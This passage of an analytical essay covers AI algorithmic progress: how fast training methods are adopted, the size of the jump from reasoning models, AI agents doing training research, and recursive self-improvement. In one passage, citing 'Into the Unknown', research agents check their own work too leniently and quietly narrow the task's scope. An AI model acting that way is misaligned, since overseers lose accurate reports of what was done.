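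Amsel, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dion3*, attribute Moonshot's later success with the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 partly to luck. Older versions of two software frameworks happened to divide data among chips in a way that suited Muon, but newer versions no longer do. Kimi K2 also had few large matrices, and Moonshot's way of splitting the model across chips spread Muon's work with little communication. To make Muon less dependent on such conditions, Amsel and colleagues rearranged the algebra, wrote low-level programs for Nvidia chips, and rebalanced only some of the rows at each step. For a model of 7 billion parameters, this cut Muon's update time from 26 times that of AdamW, the older standard, to four times.

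Other developers also had to be convinced. In a blog post on Muon, Neal quotes Jordan as seeing no relationship between how good an optimiser paper looks and whether the optimiser works ("I only trust speedruns"). Many published changes fail when re-tested, so waiting for proof is sensible, but it also delays the adoption of methods that work. By July 2026 researchers had tested Muon on two mixture-of-experts models, one of them from Nvidia's Nemotron family, in training runs of up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP. It matched or beat AdamW on both, though AdamW remained the better choice for one type of layer (*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026)). PyTorch, the most widely used software for training neural networks, now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's scaling of the updates and Moonshot's.

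The engineering continued for almost two years after the first record. The effect on the yearly trend was small, because a gain of about 1.3x is hard to see, whether it arrives over one month or 24.

### Corn and dynamos

The electric dynamo, or generator, took far longer to spread. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David noted that the first central power stations opened in 1881, yet around 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares reached about 50% roughly two decades later. Many factory owners first used a large motor to turn the overhead shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, which brought modest savings. Most of the benefit came when they gave each machine its own motor and built new, single-storey factories around the flow of materials.

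This obstacle is smaller for AI developers, who train new models from scratch every year or so and can change the design each time without tearing down a building. The nearest equivalent is the software that divides training among thousands of chips, which can be expensive to rewrite. A 40-year lag is therefore a poor guide to AI.

Griliches's results are more relevant. Seed companies had to breed separate hybrids for each region, so farmers in parts of the South started about a decade after those in Iowa. Once seed was available, farmers switched faster where the gain in profit was larger. If AI developers behave in the same way, large gains spread fastest, so slow adoption does least to smooth the largest jumps in the trend. RMSNorm, a formula for rescaling a network's internal values, fits this pattern. It was published in October 2019, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) records that OLMo,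 a family of open research models, adopted it only in its second generation. RMSNorm gave a 1.09x gain in the small-transformer ablations, so developers had little reason to adopt it quickly.

### The age of the methods in two leading models

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, with a date for each. Barnett compiled the list to find out how much compute the innovations took to develop, but the dates also show how old the methods were. The table below gives the time from each method's publication to the release of Llama 3 (23 July 2024) or, for methods found only in DeepSeek-V3, to 27 December 2024.

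| Method | Published | Age at release (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Warp specialisation, a way to organise work on a chip | February 2014 | 10.9 |
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into tokens | August 2015 | 8.9 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 7.1 |
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | 4.8 |
| Rotary position encoding | February 2021 | 3.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling rule | March 2022 | 2.3 |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | 2.2 |
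| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | January 2024 | 1.0 |
| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory | May 2024 | 0.6 |

Across all 36 innovations, the median age is 2.3 years. The middle half are between 0.9 and 4.7 years old, and the full range is 0 to 10.9. The median is 3.4 years for Llama 3 and 2.4 for DeepSeek-V3. Excluding the six innovations that came from DeepSeek or from the work on Llama 3 raises the overall median to 2.6 years.

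These ages overstate how long developers waited. Llama 3 descends from the first Llama of February 2023, which already used RMSNorm and rotary encoding, so the wait for those two methods was about 1.4 years shorter. The list covers only methods that developers eventually used, and only open models. Companies that keep their designs secret may have adopted some of these methods earlier.

A long delay before adoption does not by itself smooth the trend. If every developer adopted a 10x method exactly three years after its publication, the full jump would still appear in the trend, three years late. Smoothing depends on how spread out the adoption dates are, whereas Barnett's dates measure the length of the delay. A forecast has to treat the two separately.

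### Three histories

Google researchers presented the transformer in June 2017 as a translation system. They trained every model in the paper on a single machine with eight chips, and all the experiments together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. This first version already beat the best translation systems of the time. Researchers then applied it to other tasks, reporting the language model BERT in 2019 and the far larger GPT-3 in 2020. Work on how to scale it followed in 2020 and 2022.

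The transformer's basic design has changed little since. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka finds GPT-2 (2019) and Llama 4 (2025) surprisingly similar in structure. Developers have replaced parts such as the position encoding one at a time. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the transformer's gain is 7.2x. If that is right and adoption took three years, the transformer added at most 2x in any year. Its advantage also grew with compute, which would have spread the gain over a longer period.

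The mixture-of-experts idea dates from 1991, and a 2017 paper showed how to use it in a large language model. As Türkoğlu recounts, *Switch Transformers* simplified the method in 2022 by sending each input to only one part of the network. Only some open models used mixtures of experts in 2024. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) lists Llama 3, Falcon 2 and Qwen2.5 as dense models, and Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeek-V3 as mixtures of experts.

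DeepSeek-V3 appeared in December 2024, but Raschka says it gained wide attention and adoption only after DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 the following month. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, a newsletter article, every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 uses a mixture of experts. Open developers therefore waited about seven years, then switched in roughly two. If the gain from mixture of experts was 7x, one of the higher estimates, a two-year switch would have added about 2.6x in its steepest year.

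**FlashAttention**, developed by academic researchers in the United States, reorders the arithmetic of attention so that a chip moves less data between its fast and slow memory. The result is mathematically the same. The method appeared in May 2022, PyTorch included it from March 2023, and Llama 3 used it in July 2024.

A new generation of chips needs new code, however, so the same idea can bring gains several times. A version for Nvidia's H100 chips came out in 2024. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates that switching to it the following year cut about three seconds from a run of under three minutes in the NanoGPT contest.

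### Small records for large advances

A large advance may also be published in pieces because of how researchers choose to report it. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Greenblatt gives the example of batch normalisation, a way of rescaling values inside a network during training. Removing it from later image-recognition models would have badly hurt their performance, yet the paper that introduced it lowered the best error rate on the ImageNet test only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt suspects that the researchers stopped improving their system once they had beaten the previous best result, and left the rest of the gain to others.

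The batch normalisation paper supports the view that the advance was large. It reported that a network with batch normalisation reached the same accuracy as an existing one in 14 times fewer training steps, although the record improved by only about an eighth of a percentage point. Greenblatt concedes that researchers may behave differently when they can easily beat the record by a wide margin, as seems to have happened with residual networks, which let information skip layers.

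Some commenters replied that error rates below 5% are hard to interpret, because some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the test's labels and by then progress was happening on other tasks. One accepted that the incentive adds points to the curve but saw no reason it would prevent a jump, including one just before general AI. Another expected the incentives to stay much the same, with many people working hard on tiny improvements to a fairly mature technology.

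The argument is convincing for academic benchmarks, where researchers can publish any new record, however small the improvement. It is weaker for training efficiency, because a company that can cut the cost of a training run from $100 million to $10 million has no reason to stop at $90 million. The company may still publish only part of what it knows.

### Whether the lags have shortened

Barnett's list is not enough to tell whether the delay has shortened, even though its newest methods have the shortest lags. The methods from before 2022 all have lags of at least 2.6 years, and those from 2023 onwards all have lags of at most 1.3 years. The recent lags have to be short, because a method published in 2023 cannot have waited longer than the time between its publication and the models' release. The list leaves out methods from 2023 that developers adopted in 2026.

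Adoption looks fast in some cases. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 used DeepSeek's sparse attention in February 2026, less than five months after DeepSeek released a model with it. But sparse attention in general dates from 2019, so the delay depends on which step counts as the invention.

Developers also appear to copy one another's code more. Türkoğlu examined the language-model designs in a widely used open library and counted those that take at least two of their three main components from another model. The share rose from 13% in 2023 to 57% in 2024, 81% in 2025 and 88% in 2026 up to mid-November. Llama was the most common source. But around 2024 the library began defining new models as edits of old ones, so some or all of the rise may come from that change rather than from more copying in the designs themselves.

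Lags may also be getting shorter because inventors now test new methods at larger scale, which leaves other developers less to check. Barnett estimates that the compute used to develop each new method grew about 2.5x a year, excluding methods that needed almost none. The experiments for one 2024 method, which trains a model to predict several tokens at once, used nearly 10,000 times as much compute as those for the transformer. Scientists are also adopting each generation of language models faster, according to *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026), but choosing a finished model is much easier than changing how to train one.

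The evidence suggests that a leading developer can now get a promising, openly published method into a large model within a year. It is unknown whether the typical method spreads faster than it did in 2020.

### Jumps that would arrive all at once

A method that needs no new code, chips or tuning could skip most of these stages. The Chinchilla rule came close, because any developer could apply it in the next training run. A developer who had followed Kaplan's rule exactly would have gained the full 3.7x in a single model, or more with a larger budget.

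Methods that are easy to use are not always adopted quickly, though. Thirteen of the methods on Barnett's list give mathematically identical results, so they pose little risk to a model's quality. Yet their median age is 2.6 years, compared with 2.3 for the others. Many of them divide training among chips, which developers need to do only once their models are too large for a single machine.

Secrecy could also hide the gradual stages. The nuclear weapon is Korzekwa's clearest exception to the pattern of poor first versions. The Manhattan Project needed a usable bomb quickly, and material was too scarce to use on crude test devices, so the engineers solved many practical problems before the first explosion. A company that tuned a new method privately for two years, with its own software and training runs, could likewise release a model that looked like a sudden jump to outsiders, even though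 the gain had built up in steps inside the company.

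## The arrival of reasoning models as a test case

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with only a general description of how it had trained the model, so outsiders saw the invention arrive all at once. Earlier language models learned mostly from existing text and usually began answering straight away. OpenAI gave o1 a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. This is easiest with problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. As a result, o1 writes a long chain of thought before it answers, splitting the problem into steps, correcting mistakes and trying another approach when one fails. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's scores rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking.

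The gains were large but uneven. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, the score rose from 51% to 77%. On the broad knowledge test MMLU, the score rose only from 88% to 91%. Human evaluators did not prefer the early version, o1-preview, to GPT-4o on some language tasks.

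### A tenfold gain, half of it from longer thinking

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating benchmark scores to pretraining compute across OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. The result on GPQA was about 9x.

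The result is sensitive to the shape of the curve. If each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a correct answer, a model that scores 50% (odds of 1 to 1) would need 10 times as much compute to reach 75% (3 to 1) and 100 times as much to reach 90% (9 to 1). Raising the target score from 75% to 90% therefore makes the estimated gain ten times larger.

Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on mathematics tests and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they treated as one model before and after reasoning training. The estimates ranged from 1x to 100x and centred on about 10x, which they consider plausibly larger than the transformer's gain, at least on these benchmarks.

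Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, which makes it possible to separate the gain from reasoning training from the gain from longer thinking. Each contributed about half of the log gain, or roughly 3x. The full 10x still counts as a compute-equivalent gain, because reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute. But longer thinking makes the model more expensive to run. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Higher running costs therefore offset part of the saving in training compute, and the training method alone falls well short of a tenfold breakthrough.

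The estimate could be too low or too high. Newer GPT models had better methods as well as more compute, so the curve attributes too much of their improvement to compute and probably makes the gain from reasoning look too small. The gain would look too large if Claude 3.7 Sonnet included improvements unrelated to reasoning. The gain also varies by benchmark. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on competition mathematics as on GPQA, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement.

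### The size of the step

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, the best score rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 136.6 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1. How many years of past progress this jump equals depends heavily on which earlier rate one uses.

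| Earlier trend | Points a year | Jump, beyond the 12 weeks that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2.0 years |
| Line through the best conventional models, 2023 to February 2025 | 6.4 | 0.8 years |
| Epoch AI's earlier fit, from December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.6 years |

The rate of 3.0 is probably too low because it is measured from GPT-4, which was so far ahead of its rivals that the record hardly moved for a year. All three results are far below the ten years that AI Impacts required for a moderate jump.

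A tenfold gain should produce a jump of about this size. Training compute grew about fivefold a year, and Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at 2.7x a year, for a combined 13.5x a year. At that pace, a 10x gain equals about 11 months of ordinary progress. Even if it arrived in a single day, it could be hard to distinguish from a good year in a record of capabilities. GPT-4.5, a conventional model, also passed o1-mini's score only five and a half months later, though it probably took much more compute to train.

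METR's time horizon measure shows no jump in September 2024, when o1-preview came out. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that it completes with a given reliability, here 50%. On METR's original task set, the time horizon rose from 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 22.2 minutes for o1-preview in September. That is a 19% rise in 12 weeks, compared with the 29% expected from the pre-2024 growth rate of about 3x a year given in *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In October, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length before answering, reached 29.6 minutes. The large increases came with the full o1 in December (39 minutes) and its successor o3 in April 2025 (91 minutes).

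The pace did change. Growth of 3x a year means a doubling about every 230 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 89-day figure is equivalent to about 17x a year, but it is uncertain. METR's previous task set gave 109 days for the same period, and METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. In a post for METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the measure warned that many people overstate the measure's precision.

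### Why the trend seems to turn before o1

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two straight lines to the best scores on the index and estimated that progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024, several months before o1. The whole 90% interval for that date, March 2023 to August 2024, also falls before o1.

*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another LessWrong post, did the same with METR's data. It refitted the lines thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the data points. Half of the estimated dates for the change fell before late April 2024 and 95% before mid-May. The post rules out training on human feedback as the cause because that method dates from 2022. Its author leans towards chain of thought, although the trend seems to change months before o1-preview. He or she considers the separate lines fitted to models with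 and without chain of thought good evidence for this.

For the Epoch index, an early date is what one would expect even if nothing had changed before o1. Epoch AI forced its two lines to meet, so the fit cannot contain a sudden step. If the true trend jumps by J points at time t₀ and its slope rises from b₁ to b₂, the later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one at

t = t₀ − J/(b₂ − b₁)

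In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fits separate lines to reasoning and conventional models without forcing the lines to meet. The lines are 4.7 points apart at o1's release and have slopes of 14.2 and 6.4 points a year. The formula puts their meeting point 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024. This estimate is approximate because the two kinds of model overlap in time, but it makes the April date poor evidence of an earlier cause. The argument does not explain METR's data, where o1-preview made no visible jump and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional model, was already on the faster trend.

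### A steeper slope, a long build-up or more money

If o1 was a breakthrough, most of its effect came later. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated*, an April 2026 report by Epoch AI, tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability by repeatedly fitting each curve to earlier data and checking its predictions against later data. On three of the measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests), separate lines for reasoning and conventional models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models showed a single jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of conventional models.

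If the conventional line were extended to June 2026, it would be 18 points below the reasoning line on the index. About a quarter of that gap comes from the original step of 4.7 points, and the rest comes from the steeper slope. But nobody can check the extended line, because Epoch AI counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model. Several curves that bend upwards gradually also predicted well, and Epoch AI accepts that real accelerations may be more continuous than a model with one break allows.

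The case for a gradual build-up starts with the history of reasoning models. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison describes o1 as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompting trick from a May 2022 paper. Researchers had also trained models on step-by-step solutions. Readers of the LessWrong post on METR's trend suspected that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the model was unusually good at programming for its time. They also pointed to a 2024 paper on GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, which opened the approach to other developers.

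The scores of conventional models support this account more than their average gain of 6.4 points a year suggests. The best conventional score rose by 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, then by 11.1 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The slope with reasoning models is more than double the two-year average, but only about 30% higher than the slope in that second year. The flat first year may be partly due to measurement error, since the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130. If its true score was near the bottom of that range, the gains in the two years would be much more alike.

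Developers were also spending more. Epoch AI notes that they began using more compute to run models, more reinforcement learning and long written reasoning within the same few months, so the causes are hard to separate. *METR time horizons now 10x year* links the faster pace to the growing share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning. According to estimates in Epoch AI's data, reinforcement learning used about 10% as much compute as pretraining for o3 and between 10% and 100% as much for xAI's Grok 4, released three months later. Starting from o3's proportion, a developer could increase reinforcement learning tenfold while less than doubling its total training compute. The steeper slope would then come from both higher spending and the new method, which gave developers something cheap to scale up.

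More training compute cannot explain the jump of September 2024. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3 with an estimated 18% more compute, and the score on the index rose from 133.1 to 139.7, as large an increase as the whole September jump. This may understate the effect of reasoning training, because DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on output from an earlier version of R1. Total training compute does not explain the later slope well either. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis which found that GPT-5 used less of it than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores 12 points higher.

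### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Repeating the DeepSeek comparison for each new generation of models would show whether reasoning training gave scores a one-time boost or made them improve faster. If it added about seven points to every base model, something else would have to explain the faster trend. If the gain grew with each generation, reasoning training would be the likely cause. Every comparison would need the same thinking budget, because a longer chain of thought raises scores even when training has not improved.

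The build-up account predicts that o1's jump in scores would shrink if earlier models were given long step-by-step prompts and as many tokens as o1 used. Researchers could test this by rescoring conventional models from 2022 to mid-2024 under those conditions. Laboratories could help by disclosing when they began reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Testing the spending account would require plotting scores against all the compute used to train and run each model, including reinforcement learning. If the acceleration disappeared from that graph, spending would be enough to explain it. Companies publish too little about their compute for outsiders to draw the graph.

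*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, measures the time horizons of models that must answer without any chain of thought. These horizons have doubled only about once a year since 2019. If larger budgets or better data had sped up everything at once, their growth should have sped up too. The slower pace suggests that written reasoning was responsible for much of the acceleration. The comparison with METR is loose, though, because Ward and colleagues used question sets instead of long software tasks. One doubling time for the whole period could also hide a change of pace.

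The fourth measure in Epoch AI's April report, an index based on the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The result is consistent with a breakthrough that sped up progress mainly where developers applied it, in mathematics and programming with easily checked answers. The evidence is limited, because WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models.

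The agreement between the Epoch index and METR's time horizon is also weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it seems. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the 2024 change in both may come from a shared flaw in measurement. Modelling assumptions determine how much ability one point on the index represents, and the choice of benchmarks depends partly on what current models can do. On balance, the evidence suggests that a large invention sped up progress on checkable tasks, after conventional models had probably already begun to improve faster. It is still unknown how much of the speed-up came from the invention and how much from the money that followed it.

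## What automated AI research does to the mix of small and large steps

AI agents are language models that can write code, start training runs and act on the results with little help. Developers now use them to search for better training methods. If agents run far more experiments than people could, they may add many small improvements, make a breakthrough more likely, or both. Which of these happens depends mainly on whether the extra experiments are as good and as varied as those of human researchers.

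### Ten times as many attempts

In Kortum's model, the best of n attempts grows as n^(1/a), where a is the tail index. Ten times as many attempts multiply the best result by about 4.6 when a = 1.5 and by about 2.2 when a = 3. Extra attempts help more when the tail is heavier (smaller a).

Extra attempts also produce more results of every other size. If agents' attempts were like people's, small and large gains would become more frequent in the same proportion, so the mix would stay the same. The mix would shift toward small gains if agents found mostly small ones. The table compares the two cases, starting from the illustrative rates used earlier (three 1.2x gains a year, one 2x gain every two years and one 10x gain every five years).

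| | Original rates | Three times as many 1.2x gains | Three times as many gains of every size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly gain | 3.9x | 12x | 58x |
| Yearly variation, relative to the average | 87% | 52% | 50% |
| Share of log gain from 10x gains | 34% | 19% | 34% |
| Chance of a 10x gain in a given year | 18% | 18% | 45% |

The trend becomes steadier by almost the same amount in both cases, so a steadier trend would not show whether agents were finding breakthroughs.

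The best-of-n formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose 10,000 runs consist of 100 ideas with 100 variants each, and all variants of an idea perform about equally well. The best result is then the best of 100 draws. For a = 3, this result is about 4.6 times the smallest possible gain, compared with 21.5 times for 10,000 independent draws.

### Agents in the NanoGPT speedrun

By April 2026, four records in the NanoGPT contest credited an AI agent alongside a human contributor. METR graded all four as shallow or moderate, and none as an original invention. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes two of them. One replaced slow Python loops with faster library calls and saved about 1.2% of training time, and the other merged two chip operations and saved about 0.9%. Another agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings,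 which people had missed for months.

Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. About a third of all records since early 2025 were inventions, so four in a row without one would happen by chance about 20% of the time. The teams also did not disclose how many attempts failed or how much people guided the agents.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, on a separate track of the contest. Contestants on this track try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible, changing only the optimizer and related settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 hours of chip time. Their best recipe took 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

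The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they relied on people for new methods. In one session, Prime Intellect allowed only ideas that passed a novelty check, and none of those ideas improved on the baseline. Between sessions, the human record overtook the agents, and the agents' final recipes used methods that human contestants had recently published.

The agents also rejected some ideas too early. They sometimes tested a new optimizer without first retuning basic settings such as the learning rate. Prime Intellect gives SOAP, an alternative to Muon, as an example from the first session, but both agents' final recipes included a form of it. The company's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, and they regard the result as a lower bound on what agents can do.

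Later agents have worked for longer without stopping. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Prime Agent* that an agent repeatedly improved its own best result during an 85.5-hour run, with 19 validated records. They tried three models with different supporting software, and the choice of software made little difference to the final records.

### What a further 1% costs

In July 2026 METR compared the cost of human and agent progress on the main track. Two prolific contestants told METR how long their records had taken, and a language model estimated the effort behind the others. Together, these figures suggest that each further 1% of speedup takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

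METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including chip time, to improve a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, gained about 1.5% and 1%, while $10,000 of human labour would buy about 4% at METR's rate. Opus 4.8 gained more than human labour would for the same money only up to about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 only up to about $2,300.

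These crossover points depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a further 1% cost $1,000 of labour, people would catch up with Opus 4.8 at $120, and if it cost $10,000, at $14,400. METR's estimate also leaves out the earlier research that contestants borrowed from. Chip time made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, and METR thinks a better setup would reduce it a lot without raising the maximum speedup much. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, but described most of them as fiddling with settings.

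### Why a second run finds less

If an agent can find a 1% gain for less than a person can, a developer might expect ten runs to find ten such gains. Cunningham and Shetty explain why this fails by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. People can eventually pick any apple, while agents pick quickly but reach only a share λ of them. The share of apples left is

λ × e^(−h − g) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h)

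where h and g measure the human and agent effort so far. Suppose agents can reach 30% of the apples and nobody has picked any yet. A run with g = 2 collects 26% of all the apples. A second run of the same size collects only 3.5%, because few apples within reach are left.

Cunningham and Shetty cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy that fits this pattern. Over about two days, his agent tried roughly 700 changes to a small language model's training code and kept about 20, which together cut training time by about 11%. The average successful change therefore cut it by about half a percent.

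In this model, each new generation of agents brings a burst of gains, which then stop until a better generation arrives. Cunningham and Shetty still expect total progress to look smooth, because companies release models often and each human discovery gives agents something new to refine.

An apple's height stands for how hard an idea is to find, which is different from how valuable the idea is. An easy idea could be very valuable, as the Chinchilla rule was. But people have searched for easy ideas in language-model training for years, so the valuable ideas that remain are probably hard to find.

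### Research without a score

The speedrun gives agents a number to improve, but inventing a new architecture involves choosing what to test and deciding whether a disappointing result is final. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested these skills in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each paper's main question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional chip time. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

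The agents did all the engineering without help, and the reviewers found their first hypotheses reasonable. But the agents started with their most ambitious ideas, rejected them after small tests and settled for weaker ones. One had planned at least 36 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. The other rejected six approaches in 14 hours and never tried a new one in the remaining 110. A search like this is biased against large inventions because it tests the most ambitious ideas least thoroughly.

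Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

Other research points to similar limits. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), agents tried to write follow-ups to 15 papers from US national laboratories, in directions the original scientists had suggested. The agents checked their own work too leniently, seldom abandoned failing approaches and reduced the scope of the task without saying so. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do. In one older test, reviewers judged a language model's ideas more novel than researchers'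 ideas, but the advantage disappeared once experts had carried the ideas out.

Lack of variety was also the main limit in *Athanor* (2026), a system in which agents run post-training from start to finish for about $12,000. Once the practical obstacles were gone, the clearest remaining problem was that the agents' ideas were too alike, which lowers the effective number of attempts in the best-of-n formula.

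### Small gains or long shots

The evidence so far suggests that agents mostly add small gains. They could also produce large ones, because testing an unusual design once took weeks of engineering and agents can now do much of that work. They also draw on many fields, and some useful ideas come from distant ones. In November 2024, for example, a speedrun contestant cut training time by 8% with a pattern of connections from a 2015 image-processing network.

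Cunningham (2025) argues in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that how much AI helps research depends on how ideas relate to one another. If every idea is an independent random draw, intelligence does not help anyone choose what to test, and the number of tests limits progress. If good ideas share a hidden structure, AI could find it and help a great deal. Progress in training methods probably lies somewhere between these extremes, since researchers can predict some results but most published changes fail when others re-test them.

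Incentives may also push developers towards small steps. In the economic model of *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI makes it easier to combine distant fields but also makes new products replace old ones faster, so inventors have less time to profit from a radical idea. The shorter window matters less for training efficiency, because a developer that cuts the cost of its next large run tenfold recovers its investment at once.

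### The cost of testing at scale

Agents can write experiments easily, but they still need chips to run them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Unless the supply of chips also grows, agents can choose better experiments but can't run many more.

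The contestants METR interviewed did not have this problem, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. But their experiments were small. Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs took about 1.4 chip-hours each. If inventions showed their advantage only in runs a thousand times as large, the same chip-hours could test ten ideas instead of 10,000. By the best-of-n formula, the best result would be 10 times smaller for a = 3 and 100 times smaller for a = 1.5.

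The gains from the transformer and the Chinchilla rule grew with scale, so this restriction may affect the largest inventions most. Agents could partly avoid it by testing an idea at several small sizes and checking whether its advantage grows with size. These tests take much less compute than a large run, but they can mislead if the pattern changes at larger scale.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

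Many small gains could still change the pace of progress if better models found further gains faster. In the simplest model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, this feedback becomes self-sustaining when

return to research × research productivity gained per index point × 6.5 > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index rises by an estimated 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of compute rises by 1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that efficiency and inputs both roughly triple each year, so the return is 1. Each index point must then raise research productivity by at least 15%.

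To estimate the actual figure, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen 16 points since early 2025, which implies a productivity gain of about 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the feedback falls short of the threshold, though they expect it to strengthen.

The result depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. If efficiency grew 10x a year, Anson Ho's best guess, while research inputs still tripled, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would be enough. But if AI had only doubled productivity, the top of the range that technical workers reported to METR, the estimate would be about 4%, below both thresholds.

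Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be temporary. Agents most quickly improve the parts of training that take few resources to check, such as the code that runs on a chip, and the other parts then limit the overall gain. If two parts each use half the compute, cutting one part's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". To sustain it, agents would also have to improve the parts that take more resources to check, including the architecture.

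## How likely a successor to the transformer is

AI agents mostly refine the transformer, as do most people who work on training methods. Replacing it would be a much larger step, and such replacements have been too rare to estimate a reliable rate. A forecaster can still get a rough probability by counting past replacements, then adjusting for how well current alternatives perform.

### Turning a count into a probability

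Suppose major shifts arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of none in the next t years is then e^(−λt). With k shifts over the past T years, the obvious estimate of λ is k/T. Three shifts in the 14 years from autumn 2012 to autumn 2026 give a rate of 0.21 a year and a 66% chance of at least one more within five years. But this method treats a rate based on three events as exact, and if there had been no past shifts, it would give a zero chance of any future shift.

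A Bayesian calculation avoids both problems. It gives every possible rate a starting weight, then adjusts the weights according to how well each rate explains the count. The Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, is a standard choice for someone who knows little in advance. It gives a rate of λ a weight proportional to 1/√λ. The probability of k shifts in T years is proportional to λᵏ × e^(−λT), so the adjusted weight is

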